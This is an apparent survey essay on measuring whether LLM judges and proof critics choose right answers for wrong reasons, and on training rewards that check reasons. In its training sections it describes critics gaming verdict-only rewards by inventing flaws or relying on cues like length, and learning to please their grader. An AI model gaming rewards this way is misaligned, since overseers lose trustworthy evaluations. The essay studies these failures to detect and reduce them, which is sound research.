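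Accuracy does not predict how often these judges are right for the wrong reason. All six are within six points of each other on accuracy, so the guessing model predicts that similar shares of their correct verdicts are lucky, between 25% and 35%. The measured rates range from 5.6% to 59%. RRM-32B's rate is far above the prediction, which suggests that it often relies on something correlated with the better answer, such as length or layout. Rates far below the prediction suggest that many of a judge's "wrong" choices weren't guesses, and that the judge may have had a decent reason for preferring the answer that people liked less.

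Lai and colleagues conclude that judges give better reasons when they think at length before answering. With thinking, the rate of spurious reasons fell for GPT-5 (from 20.5% to 11.7%) and Claude, but rose for DeepSeek (from 24.9% to 29.5%).

### Counting people's reasons one by one

A single pass or fail for an explanation hides how much of it was right. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead counts how many of the human annotators' reasons a judge finds. Its framework, MetaJudge, starts from 1,000 HelpSteer3 pairs in four areas: code, science and technology, general conversation, and other languages. GPT-5 split the annotators' comments on each pair into separate points, dropping vague remarks, duplicates and statements that contradicted each other. Only pairs with three to seven points were kept, with an average of 4.4 points per pair.

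The judge lists its reasons in order of importance before choosing an answer. Another model then matches this list with the human one and gives each match a score *s*<sub>ij</sub> between 0 and 1, where *i* is a human reason and *j* a judge's reason. Each reason can appear in only one match. Among all the allowed sets of matches π, the method takes the one with the highest total:

$$S_{\text{total}} = \max_{\pi}\sum_{(i,j)\in\pi}s_{ij}.$$

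Rationale Consistency is the average share of the human reasons that the judge recovered. If pair *k* has *h*<sub>k</sub> human reasons and a total matching score of *S*<sub>k</sub>, it is

$$RC = \frac{1}{N}\left(\frac{S_1}{h_1}+\frac{S_2}{h_2}+\dots+\frac{S_N}{h_N}\right).$$

In the paper's main example, a user asks for advertisements for something called Tips, on the theme of playing your game in advance to relieve stress, with a "count limit 100". People preferred answer B and made four points:

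1. Answer A never mentions the name Tips.
2. A uses hashtags, which don't suit advertisements.
3. A goes over 100 characters.
4. B leaves out the idea of playing in advance.

OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o3-mini both chose B. o3 counted the characters and identified both the missing name and B's omission of "in advance", so it recovered three of the four points. o3-mini recovered none. It cited B's emoji and clear labels as strengths, along with B's claim that its advertisements were under 100 characters, which o3-mini did not check.

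Across the benchmark, the two models had similar accuracy, but o3-mini's Rationale Consistency was almost 50% lower. The 19 models tested included GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and even the best scored only about 0.4 on Rationale Consistency.

Rationale Consistency measures recall, so this doesn't mean that 60% of the best judges' reasons were wrong. A judge that named only the decisive flaw in each pair would score about a quarter. The metric also averages over all pairs, including those where the judge chose the wrong answer. And not every human point supports the verdict. The fourth point about the Tips advertisements, for example, counts against B, the answer that people preferred.

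The MetaJudge researchers call the mismatch "deceptive alignment", which can mislead readers who know the term from AI safety. There it usually means that a model behaves well during training strategically, to keep a different goal. In this paper it means only that a judge picks the right answer for the wrong reasons, so o3-mini's praise for emoji is not evidence that it intended to deceive anyone.

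### Comparing only the core reasons

The third measurement comes from *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, the paper that attributed wrong reasons to the ease of guessing between two options. Its method, RM-NLHF, compares a judge's critique with the human critique but tries to ignore minor points. In one example, the judge compares two answers on the causes of the French Revolution, calls both factually correct, and prefers the first for its structure. The human critic also preferred the first, but because the second was inaccurate, for instance in blaming the revolution mainly on Louis XVI's weakness. If the human is right, the judge's reason is superficial and also relies on the false claim that both answers are correct.

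A model extracts the core reasons from both critiques and counts how many match in meaning and concern the same answer. With *n*<sub>h</sub> human reasons, *n*<sub>j</sub> judge's reasons and *m* matches, the F1 score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2m}{n_h+n_j}.$$

In training, Wang and colleagues count a critique as correct if F1 is above 0.5, which means that four times the number of matches must exceed the total number of reasons on both sides. This rule can be demanding when the human critique contains a fatal error, such as a serious factual mistake, because only that error then counts and *n*<sub>h</sub> is 1. A judge that names the error along with one other core reason gets 0.67 and passes, but with two others it gets exactly 0.5 and fails.

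On HelpSteer3, the rate of correct choices with flawed critiques was 26.10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33.62% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44.24% for a specialised 7-billion-parameter judge. The passage reporting these figures does not make clear whether they are shares of all pairs or only of the pairs where the judge chose correctly. The second reading is much more likely, because the introduction describes the problem as affecting a share of correct predictions, and a later section writes the same quantity as P(process = 0 | outcome = 1), the probability of a flawed critique given a correct choice.

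The choice of reading makes a noticeable difference. The paper puts the accuracy of Gemini on HelpSteer3 at 82.1% and that of Claude at 80.4%, which gives:

| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Published figure | 26.1% | 33.6% |
| If it is conditional, the share of all pairs | 21.4% | 27.0% |
| If it is joint, the share of right choices | 31.8% | 41.8% |

The gap between conditional and joint rates is much larger for inaccurate judges. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, the study that planted an error in one of two answers, reports both rates for a subset of hard items. On these items, GPT-4o-mini gave a good reason for 75% of its right choices, not far below Claude Sonnet 4.5's 86%. But GPT-4o-mini chose correctly so rarely that it got both the choice and the reason right in only 20% of pairs, compared with 77% for Claude.

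### Why the rates differ so much

R-Align and RM-NLHF both tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on HelpSteer3 and measured the share of its correct choices that it made for wrong reasons. R-Align found 12.4% and RM-NLHF found 26.1%. The studies used different prompts and may have used different response pairs, but much of the gap probably comes from how they define a right reason.

The papers differ first in the reference critiques they use. RM-NLHF used human-written critiques. In R-Align, Gemini 3 Pro rewrote annotators' comments as a single explanation, with instructions to put objective errors ahead of matters of taste when annotators disagreed. A judge that looks for objective errors will match such a reference more easily than a reference that keeps people's varied tastes. Gemini 3 Pro also had the lowest spurious rate, perhaps partly because it was being compared with its own writing. MetaJudge started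 from the same kind of comments but kept only criticisms, so a judge gets no credit for naming a strength of the better answer, even if annotators praised it.

The measures also treat missing and additional reasons differently. Suppose people gave three core reasons for preferring an answer, one of them decisive. The three methods would probably score these judges as follows:

| The judge gives | R-Align | Rationale Consistency | RM-NLHF |
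|---|---|---|---|
| Only the decisive reason | Pass | 0.33 | Fail (F1 = 0.50) |
| The decisive reason and one other from the list | Pass | 0.67 | Pass (F1 = 0.80) |
| The decisive reason and two that people didn't mention | Pass | 0.33 | Fail (F1 = 0.33) |
| The two lesser reasons from the list | Fail | 0.67 | Pass (F1 = 0.80) |
| Three sound reasons that people didn't mention | Fail | 0 | Fail (F1 = 0) |

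The first judge's explanation contains no errors. R-Align passes it, RM-NLHF fails it for leaving out too much, and MetaJudge gives it a third of the credit. All three give the last judge no credit, although its reasons are sound. An omission can therefore count as a wrong reason under any of these methods, and none of the headline figures measures the share of judges' explanations that are false.

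### When several reasons are legitimate

The main objection to all three measurements comes from the last row of the table. A preference can have several good reasons, unlike a division in the pencil problem, which is either right or wrong, so a judge that disagrees with one reader's reason hasn't necessarily made an error. Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *PRIMEAPE*, make this point about their own benchmark, in which people compared answers in seven languages on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. In about 10% of the comparisons, the annotator preferred different answers on different criteria. Someone who cared more about naturalness than relevance could have chosen differently, or made the same choice for a different reason.

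The Tips example shows how easily this happens. The user asked for a "count limit 100" without saying whether that meant characters or words. At least one of Answer A's four advertisements is longer than 100 characters, but together they total about 65 words. A judge that took the limit to mean words would have had no reason to object to A's length, and MetaJudge would have marked that judge down for missing a point. The complaint about hashtags is also a matter of taste, and o3 was the stronger judge even though it didn't make that complaint.

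MetaJudge's clean-up can also remove good reasons. In another example, a user claims that a "Geoffrey Hurd" admitted being hypnotised by Margaret Thatcher. GPT-5 objected that one reply turned to Geoffrey Howe and ignored Douglas Hurd, who was also one of her ministers. An annotator had remarked that Hurd's first name was Douglas, but the clean-up discarded this as extraneous. GPT-5 still got full marks because it had also made all three points on the list. If it had made only the point about Hurd, it would have scored zero.

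Lai and colleagues acknowledge the objection but consider it more theoretical than practical. They argue that if many different reasons were equally good, strong models would often fail to match the reference, whereas GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rarely fail. The low failure rates show that strong models can usually find the reference reason, but not that it is the only good reason or the one that led people to choose as they did, because models may agree with each other for other reasons.

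In *PRIMEAPE*, the five best judges also agreed with each other more than with people (0.46 against 0.28 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). On 9% of comparisons, all five gave the same verdict and the human annotator gave another. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) had three models and three people rate legal reasoning about cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The models agreed with each other more than the people did on how comprehensive the reasoning was (0.41 against 0.09), and each model's ratings correlated only weakly with the people's average. Where people agree this little, matching a model-written reference or one person's reasons is only weak evidence of what another person would consider the right reason.

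People's stated reasons may not explain their own choices. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), 50 people compared AI-written texts, and the researchers secretly swapped each person's preferred answer with the rejected one four times. Thirty-nine noticed none of the swaps. Some then cited features of the answer they had rejected, as if explaining why they had chosen it. A reference built from such comments would record reasons unrelated to the original preference.

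The objection therefore weakens any absolute claim about how often judges are wrong. The 0.4 for the best models in MetaJudge is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the merged points a single careful person would have listed. The same limitation applies to *PRIMEAPE*, where an automatic measure found that when judges agreed with a person's verdict, their explanations covered 36–39% of the person's reasoning. Mikhailov and colleagues note that the human explanations may leave out other valid reasons, and each comparison had only one annotator.

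Comparisons between judges are more reliable. RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B faced the same pairs, references and grader, and were right about equally often. If good but unlisted reasons were the main cause of failure, both judges should have failed at similar rates. They could explain the 19-point gap only if RRM-32B were much better than Qwen3-14B at finding good reasons that the annotators overlooked, which is unlikely given that RRM-32B's preferences made a chatbot worse.

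The objection is also weaker where one answer has a known fault. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, the planted error is the main reason to prefer the other answer, but some judges missed it. On the hard subset, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a supporting reason for only 44% of its right choices and Llama 3.3 70B for 46%. The samples were very small, with 95% intervals of 11–78% and 23–77%, and the grader sometimes rejected a sound reason. Even at the upper ends of these intervals, more than a fifth of the right choices would lack a reason the grader accepted.

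## How far the grading of reasons can be trusted

Any measured rate of wrong reasons depends on a grader, and graders make mistakes. A grader may reject a correct explanation because its wording differs from the reference, or accept a false one because it sounds right. Most graders in these studies are language models.

### Grading with and without a reference

A reference-based grader compares the critic's explanation with a recorded flaw or an expert's explanation. A reference-free grader has only the problem, the answer and the critique, and must work out whether the explanation is true. For the pencil problem, a reference-based grader only has to match "76 ÷ 4 is 19" to the recorded error, while a reference-free grader has to do the division. With a long proof, reference-free grading can be almost as hard as writing the critique.

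While developing RM-NLHF, Wang and colleagues compared the two methods on 49 critiques of answer pairs from HelpSteer3. They labelled each critique as correct or incorrect by hand, then had three models grade it. Without a reference, the model judged the critique directly. With one, it listed the points in the human's critique and the judge's, and the overlap (measured by F1) decided the grade. One version used every point and another only the core ones. The table gives the number of critiques graded correctly:

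| Grader | No reference | All human points | Core human points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36 (73%) | 42 (86%) | 45 (92%) |
| GPT-5 mini | 24 (49%) | 38 (78%) | 42 (86%) |
| GPT-4o mini | 13 (27%) | 37 (76%) | 36 (73%) |

All three graders did better with a human critique as a reference, which is fairly convincing evidence that it helps, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Gemini's improvement from 73% to 92% amounts to nine more correct grades out of 49. With so few critiques, its true accuracy could plausibly be from 60% to 84% without a reference and from 81% to 97% with one. If the reference corrected nine of Gemini's grades and spoiled none, luck is an unlikely explanation. If it corrected 13 and spoiled 4, the most that these totals allow, luck alone would produce a gap this large about 5% of the time. The sample is also far too small to rank the different ways of measuring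 overlap.

The paper doesn't report how many of the 49 critiques were correct, which makes the accuracies harder to interpret. GPT-4o mini's 27% is worse than random guessing, perhaps because it approved nearly everything in a sample of mostly flawed critiques. If 36 of the 49 were flawed, a grader that rejected every critique would match Gemini's 73%. It is also unclear whether the people who labelled the critiques had read the human-written critiques first. If they had, graders that used the same human critiques as a reference would have an advantage.

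The accuracy of a reference-free grader also depends on its prompt. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, planted errors in explanations of moral judgments and asked models to find them. Models found contradictions and invented details fairly reliably, but often missed omitted steps. They found 31% of the omissions with a general prompt and 79% with a prompt that listed the types of error. Both prompts led to false alarms on 20% of clean explanations. With a prompt specifically about omissions, models found 90% of them, but false alarms rose to 50%.

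### What the agreement figures measure

Researchers usually support their choice of grader with an agreement figure, but these figures measure different things:

| Study | Grader | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kong and colleagues | gpt-oss-120b | Experts' assessments of the critiques | 96.7% agreement |
| Wang and colleagues, MetaJudge | Qwen3 Plus | DeepSeek-R1's scores for the same judges | R² = 0.983 |
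| Lu and colleagues | GPT-5 | People's labels for 400 explanations | Errors on 9% of "mismatch" and 1.5% of "match" labels |
| Lai and colleagues | Gemini 3 Pro | People's labels for 53 explanations | F1 = 0.90 |

The VerifierBench result illustrates how much a reference can help a grader. gpt-oss-120b was among the weakest critics on that benchmark, rejecting only 39% of the flawed proofs, but when it graded critiques using the experts' annotations, it agreed with experts 96.7% of the time. Kong and colleagues do not say how many critiques the experts checked.

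The 96.7% probably also includes many cases that were easy to grade. Under the benchmark's rules, a critic that accepts a proof gets full credit if the proof is sound and none if it isn't. Reasons affect the grade only when the critic correctly rejects a flawed proof, which GPT-5.5-xhigh did in about 308 of its 888 critiques. If the experts checked a similar mix, and all their disagreements with the grader were about correct rejections, the grader was wrong on nearly 10% of those.

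The grader may make some errors even in easy cases. Claude Opus 4.8's score on sound proofs fell from 96.4% to 93.8% under the grader, although accepting a sound proof should always earn full credit. The grader infers the verdict mainly from the critic's list of errors, so it may have counted a few harmless remarks as rejections.

The R² of 0.983 for MetaJudge measures how closely the average scores from two graders, Qwen3 Plus and DeepSeek-R1, agree, not whether those scores are correct. The two averages for each judge typically differed by only 0.006, so the choice of grader hardly matters for comparing judges. But both graders worked from the same lists of human reasons and could share the same mistakes. Their averages could also agree even if they often disagreed about individual explanations.

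The figures from the vulnerability study are more useful because they separate two kinds of error. Lu and colleagues checked 200 explanations that GPT-5 had labelled "mismatch" and 200 that it had labelled "match". GPT-5 was wrong about 18 of the mismatches and 3 of the matches, so most of its mistakes were in rejecting sound explanations. The paper's combined accuracy of 94.75% does not show this imbalance.

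### Correcting a rate for the grader's mistakes

These error rates can be used to correct the study's main result, that 30.3% of correct verdicts came with a wrong reason. If 9% of the "mismatch" labels and 1.5% of the "match" labels are wrong, the corrected rate is

$$0.303 \times 0.91 + 0.697 \times 0.015 \approx 0.286.$$

On this calculation, the grader's mistakes barely matter. But the researchers measured its error rates on a sample of all the critics' outputs, including those with wrong verdicts, and the calculation assumes the same rates apply to correct verdicts alone.

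This assumption is doubtful because the two groups differ so much. GPT-5 labelled 62% of all outputs "mismatch", compared with 30% of those with correct verdicts. Lee, Zeng and colleagues, in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that this kind of correction is biased when the share of truly correct items differs between the audited sample and the data being corrected. They instead use the grader's error rates on items whose true status is known.

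Let *s* be the share of truly wrong reasons that the grader marks as wrong, and *f* the share of sound reasons that it marks as wrong. If *w* is the true rate of wrong reasons, the observed rate is *p* = *sw* + *f*(1 − *w*), which gives

$$w = \frac{p-f}{s-f}.$$

When *s* is 1, this has the same form as the earlier correction for lucky verdicts. Applying the audit's error rates to all 4,560 outputs gives these estimates:

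| | Reason truly wrong | Reason truly sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Grader says "mismatch"** | 2,590 | 256 | 2,846 |
| **Grader says "match"** | 26 | 1,688 | 1,714 |
| **Total** | 2,616 | 1,944 | 4,560 |

So *s* is 2,590/2,616, or 99%, and *f* is 256/1,944, or 13%. With these values, the formula reduces the observed 30.3% to about 20%.

There is good reason to expect a rate well below 28.6%. GPT-5 can wrongly reject only sound explanations, and these seldom accompany wrong verdicts (only 45 of the 2,166 wrong verdicts had a matching explanation). Most of the estimated 256 sound explanations it rejected should therefore be among the 725 mismatches with correct verdicts. However, the audit also found 14 sound explanations that accompanied wrong verdicts, so some of the 256 may have done so too. The true rate is probably between 20% and 29%.

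Sampling error adds to the uncertainty. With 18 errors in 200 checks, the true error rate on "mismatch" labels could plausibly be from 6% to 14%. A rate of 6% would raise the 20% estimate to 24%, and a rate of 14% would lower it to 14%. The most direct remedy would be to have people check a sample of explanations from correct verdicts only.

A grader like this also measures low rates poorly. If *f* is 13%, a critic whose reasons were all sound would still appear to give wrong reasons 13% of the time. Comparing two critics under the same grader is more reliable, as long as the grader is equally strict with both.

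Correction also requires human labels, which people could use to estimate the rate directly. Lee and colleagues show that adding a model's grades to a set of human labels makes the estimate more precise only if the model is accurate enough. None of the judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human preferences between chatbot answers, was accurate enough.

### Real flaws that the reference lacks

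A grader can also follow its instructions and still mark a true explanation as wrong. Suppose step 5 of the pencil solution said 13 × 4 = 54, and the expert had recorded only the faulty division in step 3. A critic that rejected the solution because 13 × 4 is 52 would have found a real error, but a reference-based grader would mark that reason wrong. People who checked the grader against the same reference would agree with it, so the problem would not show up in the agreement figure.

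Studies differ in how they grade a valid reason that is missing from the reference labels. For vulnerable code, Lu and colleagues count any cause other than the recorded one as a mismatch, even if the code has both bugs. The grader in VerifierBench must treat the experts' labels as correct and may not reassess the proof. It counts a complaint about an unlabelled step as false unless the step comes after the first fatal error, where the experts did not have to label anything. In MetaJudge, a sound reason that the annotators did not mention earns no credit and uses up one of the fixed number of reasons, such as five, that each judge may give.

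Few audits have measured how often this happens. The closest thing to a count is the 14 sound explanations with wrong verdicts in the vulnerability study. All 14 concern patched code, and some correctly analysed the patch instead of reporting a different problem. They don't measure how often a critic found a second real bug in vulnerable code, which the scoring would have counted as a wrong reason.

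A grader that knows only the planted flaw would reject valid critiques of other flaws, and the 2022 OpenAI study of summaries gives an idea of how many. With a model's help, people submitted an average of 0.96 valid critiques per summary but found the planted flaw in only 45% of the summaries. At least 0.45 valid critiques per summary therefore covered the planted flaw, so at most 0.51, or just over half, were about something else. The share is likely to be smaller for arithmetic, since a summary can have many minor faults.

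Using several annotators helps make references more complete if the researchers keep every distinct flaw that any annotator finds. Keeping only the examples on which annotators agree makes the references more reliable, but not necessarily more complete. For a creative-writing version of the MetaJudge benchmark, Wang and colleagues had three people annotate each of 350 examples, then dropped those on which the annotators disagreed, leaving 207.

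Another remedy is for the grader to accept explanations that match the reference and pass the rest to a person, who would decide whether each stated flaw is real. In the vulnerability study, that person would have had to read 725 explanations of correct verdicts instead of 2,394. A model could do this second check more cheaply, but it would be grading without a reference.

Researchers can also plant a single flaw in an answer they have carefully checked, so that any other flaw a critique reports is probably not real. When Park and colleagues did this with the moral explanations, two annotators confirmed the intended error in 95.8% of cases and found an unintended second error in 3.3%. Most of the unintended errors were borderline omissions that arose when a contradiction was planted.

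### When one model writes the references and grades the answers

Gemini 3 Pro had three roles in R-Align, the study of preference judges by Lai and colleagues. It wrote the reference explanations, graded the judges against them, and was itself one of the 20 judges. It also had the lowest rate of spurious reasons on all three datasets:

| Judge | HelpSteer3 | RewardBench 2 | PPE-Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
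| Gemini 3 Pro | 5.6% | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5 (thinking) | 11.7% | 3.4% | 6.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.4% | 4.8% | 8.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (thinking) | 12.5% | 5.1% | 8.7% |

The references for HelpSteer3 began as people's comments. RewardBench 2 and PPE-Preference record only which answer is better, so the researchers gave Gemini 3 Pro the label and told it to justify that choice. If it found no important difference between the answers, they told it to explain how minor factors such as tone or formatting supported the label. The resulting reference could be an after-the-fact justification, much like the spurious reasons the benchmark is meant to catch.

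When Gemini 3 Pro later judged the same pair and chose the same answer, it only had to give an argument similar to its earlier one. Its 1.7% on RewardBench 2 may therefore largely reflect consistency with itself. The PPE-Preference results add to this suspicion, because Gemini 3 Pro agreed with people's choices only 62.7% of the time there, less often than all but three of the other judges. Yet when it agreed, it almost never failed on its reasons. A judge that understood people's reasons that well would probably have predicted more of their choices.

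Gemini 3 Pro may still be the best of these judges. GPT-5 and Claude also had low rates, so the references can't consist only of Gemini's own preferences. Testing its lead would require references from people or another model, and a different grader. Lai and colleagues tried other graders while looking for a cheaper one for training. The best, gpt-oss-120b, matched Gemini 3 Pro's grades with an F1 of 91 out of 100 on RewardBench 2 and 84 on each of the other datasets. But it graded against the same references, and the paper doesn't report whether Gemini 3 Pro still came first under the new grader.

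To validate Gemini 3 Pro's grading, people graded 53 explanations from HelpSteer3, all written by Qwen3-14B for pairs where it had chosen the right answer. Measured against their grades, Gemini 3 Pro had an F1 of 0.9044. They compared the explanations with the same references Gemini used, so the F1 measures how well Gemini judges whether an explanation matches its reference, not whether the reference is right. The sample also contains none of Gemini's own explanations, so it can't show whether Gemini grades itself too generously.

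Circularity matters less when comparing models that had no part in writing the references or grading, such as RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B. The vulnerability study is also less exposed to it. GPT-5 drafted the references and graded the explanations, but it was not one of the ten critics, and an independent human check had supported its drafts.

### When readers agree with the verdict

Human graders may examine an explanation less carefully when they like its conclusion. Park and colleagues tested this with 800 people. Each person saw an image and a description of a situation, a model's verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable, and the model's explanation, which contained either one type of planted error or none. Participants first said whether the reasoning contained an error, then rated their agreement with the verdict and their trust in the model from 1 to 7.

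Participants reported an error in 39% of explanations with an omission, 69% of those with a contradiction and 66% of those with an invented detail. They also reported an error in 15.5% of the clean explanations. They didn't have to identify the error, so these scores, too, measure only the verdict, and some correct answers may have been lucky. Correcting for luck lowers the three rates to about 28%, 63% and 60%.

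People who agreed more with the verdict were less likely to report an error, although the correlation was weak (−0.29). Among those who saw a flawed explanation, agreement averaged 3.30 for people who reported an error and 4.08 for people who didn't, which is close to the 4.21 for clean explanations. The question about errors came first, so noticing an error may have lowered people's agreement, and these results don't establish that agreement made them less careful.

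The researchers assigned the tone of the explanations at random, which gives stronger evidence that tone can distract readers from the reasoning. When the wording was confident, 41% of participants reported an error, compared with 47% when it was neutral. Agreement and trust hardly changed.

An agreeable verdict also isn't necessarily correct. Half of the verdicts in this experiment contradicted the benchmark's labels, and the main results combine both halves. The closest evidence on correct verdicts comes from *FindTheFlaws*. In that study, programmers' comments on faulty arguments matched each other 26% of the time when the argument reached the right conclusion and 60% of the time when it reached the wrong one. How the researchers built that baseline may explain part of the difference.

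If correct verdicts make readers more lenient, people who check graders will miss some bad explanations. GPT-5's 1.5% error rate on "match" labels could then be an underestimate, because the people checking it may have accepted the same faulty reasoning it did. Hiding the verdict from them would reduce this risk. The vulnerability study already partly does this for its automatic grader, which compares two statements of the root cause instead of two full reports.

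## What verdict-only rewards teach a critic

Graders can help train critics as well as test them. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many outputs, a scoring rule gives each one a reward, and training makes outputs like the higher-scoring ones more common. Developers who train critics this way usually reward only the verdict, because a program can compare it with a label.

### Why an invented flaw earns full reward

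A common training method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The critic writes several critiques of the same answer, and each critique's reward *r* is compared with the rest of the group:

$$A = \frac{r-\bar{r}}{\sigma}$$

Here *r̄* is the mean and σ the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes a critique more likely if its advantage *A* is positive and less likely if *A* is negative.

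Suppose a critic writes eight critiques of the pencil solution. Two of them correct the division in step 3, four reject the solution for a flaw it doesn't have, and two accept it.

| Critique | Number | Advantage, verdict-only reward | Advantage, reason-checked reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects, true flaw | 2 | +0.58 | +1.73 |
| Rejects, invented flaw | 4 | +0.58 | −0.58 |
| Accepts | 2 | −1.73 | −0.58 |

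A verdict-only reward reinforces each invented flaw exactly as much as the true one. If all eight critiques had rejected the solution, every advantage would be zero, and the critic would learn nothing from the example, even if its reasons were bad.

A verdict-only reward discourages a critic from inventing flaws in sound answers, because that leads to the wrong verdict. This indirectly encourages the critic, somewhat, to check answers properly, since finding real flaws is one way to get more verdicts right. But the critic can also raise its reward by learning which answers tend to be flawed, perhaps from their length or style, and inventing flaws only for those.

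### How DeepSeekMath-V2 rewards explanations

DeepSeekMath-V2, a model for writing and checking mathematical proofs, has a training method designed to close this loophole. Shao and colleagues trained its critic in five steps:

1. They collected 17,503 problems that ask for proofs and had a model write solutions. Experts scored a sample of these 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound overall, with minor errors or omissions) or 0 (fatally flawed).
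2. They trained a critic to list the problems in a proof and predict the experts' score.
3. Experts graded the critic's analyses, also as 0, 0.5 or 1. They checked whether the reported problems existed and whether they justified the score.
4. The researchers trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to predict these grades.
5. They trained the critic again, with the meta-verifier's grade as part of the reward.

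If *s* is the experts' score for a proof and *s′* is the critic's, the reward for the score is

$$R_{\text{score}} = 1-|s'-s|.$$

In step 2, the critic earned this reward as long as its analysis followed the required format (*R*<sub>format</sub> = 1). It could therefore give a fatally flawed proof 0 because of an imaginary gap and receive full reward, which is the weakness that Shao and colleagues identified. Step 5 multiplies in the meta-verifier's grade, *R*<sub>meta</sub>:

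$$R_V = R_{\text{format}}\times R_{\text{score}}\times R_{\text{meta}}.$$

If the meta-verifier gives the analysis 0, the critic now gets nothing for a correct score. Multiplying by the meta-verifier's score also makes hedging harder. Under the first reward, a critic that gave every proof 0.5 would earn at least 0.5 each time, because it could never be off by more than 0.5. Under the second, it would also have to justify each 0.5 with problems that the meta-verifier accepted as real. The method probably helps less with correct acceptances, since an analysis that approves a sound proof may report no problems to check.

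On held-out proofs, the average grade of the critic's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores stayed just as accurate. So analyses can change a lot while the verdict-only score stays the same. The rise is weaker evidence that the analyses became more truthful, because the meta-verifier produced both grades and the training reward. A critic trained on a grader's scores should score higher with that grader, whether it has learned to find real problems or only to write analyses that the grader rates highly.

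A result from RM-NLHF, which compares judges' critiques with human ones, gives a reason for caution. Wang and colleagues trained a model to predict how well a judge's critique would match a human critique, then used its predictions as a reward. When they left this model unchanged, it gradually became less accurate as the judge's writing changed during training. Updating it alongside the judge kept it accurate. Experts could test the rise to 0.96 most directly by grading analyses from before and after step 5 without knowing which were which.

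#### Later uses of the method

DeepSeekMath-V2 also rewards its proof writer for assessing its own work. The proof's score has a weight of 0.76, and the self-assessment, which is graded partly on its reasons, has a weight of 0.24. A writer that produces a fatally flawed proof and accurately explains the flaw can still earn 0.24, while one that calls the same proof perfect earns nothing.

NVIDIA adopted part of this approach for its system at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) explain in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* that one of the system's models learned from about 415,000 examples, including 52,016 in which a model assessed the reliability of a critique. For another model, they largely followed DeepSeekMath-V2's reward design but set the weight of the self-assessment to zero, so training rewarded that model's proofs but not its explanations of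 their flaws.

In the MetaJudge study, Wang and colleagues say their training method extends DeepSeekMath-V2's check from mathematics to matters of preference. Kong and colleagues trained a proof critic with a similar reward, using the VerifierBench grader to compare the critic's explanations with those of experts.

### Training critics with and without a reward for reasons

Several groups have trained the same model twice, once with a reward for verdicts alone and once with a reward that also depended on the reasons. Kong and colleagues did this with Intern-S2-Preview-35B and tested it on 94 proofs they had kept out of training. These are its verdict-only scores:

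| Training | Flawed proofs rejected | Sound proofs accepted | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.6% | 76.1% | 61.5 |
| Verdict reward | 67.3% | 65.5% | 66.4 |
| Verdict and reason reward | 72.1% | 66.1% | 69.0 |

Rewarding reasons also improved the verdicts slightly. If the 94 proofs have the same mix as the full benchmark, the 4.8-point difference in detection amounts to about two flawed proofs. Adding more annotated proofs and repaired, correct ones later produced a much larger gain, raising Balanced F1 from 69.0 to 79.1.

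The verdict-only reward raised the estimated share of flaws this critic found from 36% to 50%, with the correction for luck applied to its detection and false alarm rates, so the critic didn't simply reject more. The correction doesn't separate real detection from reliance on cues, but the result is a reminder that training on verdicts can improve a critic.

#### Preference judges

Lai and colleagues ran the comparison on judges of two sizes, using R-Align, their method for training judges on reasons. Under the stricter reward, a judge earned 1 only if it chose the right answer and its explanation matched the reference. The table shows Spurious Correctness, the share of right choices with a failing explanation:

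| Judge and training | HelpSteer3 | RewardBench 2 | PPE-Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3-8B** | | | |
| None | 45.8% | 24.6% | 45.2% |
| Verdict reward | 44.6% | 25.9% | 47.4% |
| Verdict and reason reward | 34.6% | 21.7% | 34.9% |
| **Qwen3-14B** | | | |
| None | 40.0% | 20.1% | 36.9% |
| Verdict reward | 46.9% | 29.0% | 45.7% |
| Verdict and reason reward | 29.2% | 14.6% | 26.9% |

Verdict-only training clearly made the larger judge's reasons worse on all three datasets, but barely changed the smaller judge's. On HelpSteer3, the larger judge's accuracy rose from 74.1% to 75.5%, while the share of all pairs it judged correctly for the right reason fell from 44.5% to 40.1%. Rewarding reasons reduced Spurious Correctness in all six comparisons and never lowered accuracy by more than 0.1 percentage points.

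Some of that reduction may come from the judges learning what Gemini 3 Pro tends to mention, since it wrote the reference explanations for both training and testing. A different model, gpt-oss-120b, did the grading during training, so at least the judges weren't trained on the test grader's decisions.

The MetaJudge researchers found a similar decline when they compared the model's reasons with those of human annotators. Their base model recovered 25% of the annotators' reasons, compared with 21% after verdict-only training and 37% after training with a combined reward. On a separate creative-writing benchmark, the figures were 24%, 17% and 25%, so verdict-only training also reduced recovery on a new kind of text, while the combined reward raised it by only one percentage point.

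DeepSeek-R1 also labeled the faults in each reason. The share of reasons that praised one answer without comparing it with the other rose from 17.8% to 62.0% with verdict-only training, but was 0.05% with the combined reward. Throughout training, the two versions earned almost the same reward for their verdicts, so a developer who watched only that number would have missed the decline in the quality of the reasons.

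The combined reward multiplies the verdict reward, 1 or 0, by a score for the judge's ranked list of reasons. If people gave *h* reasons, the score is

$$R_{\text{rationale}} = \frac{1}{h}\sum_{k} P_k\, I_k,$$

where *I*<sub>k</sub> is 1 if the judge's *k*th reason matches a human one and 0 otherwise, and *P*<sub>k</sub> is the share of its first *k* reasons that match. Suppose people gave three reasons, and the judge's first and third reasons match. Its score is (1 + 2/3)/3, or 0.56. If it moved the unmatched reason to the end, it would score (1 + 1)/3, or 0.67.

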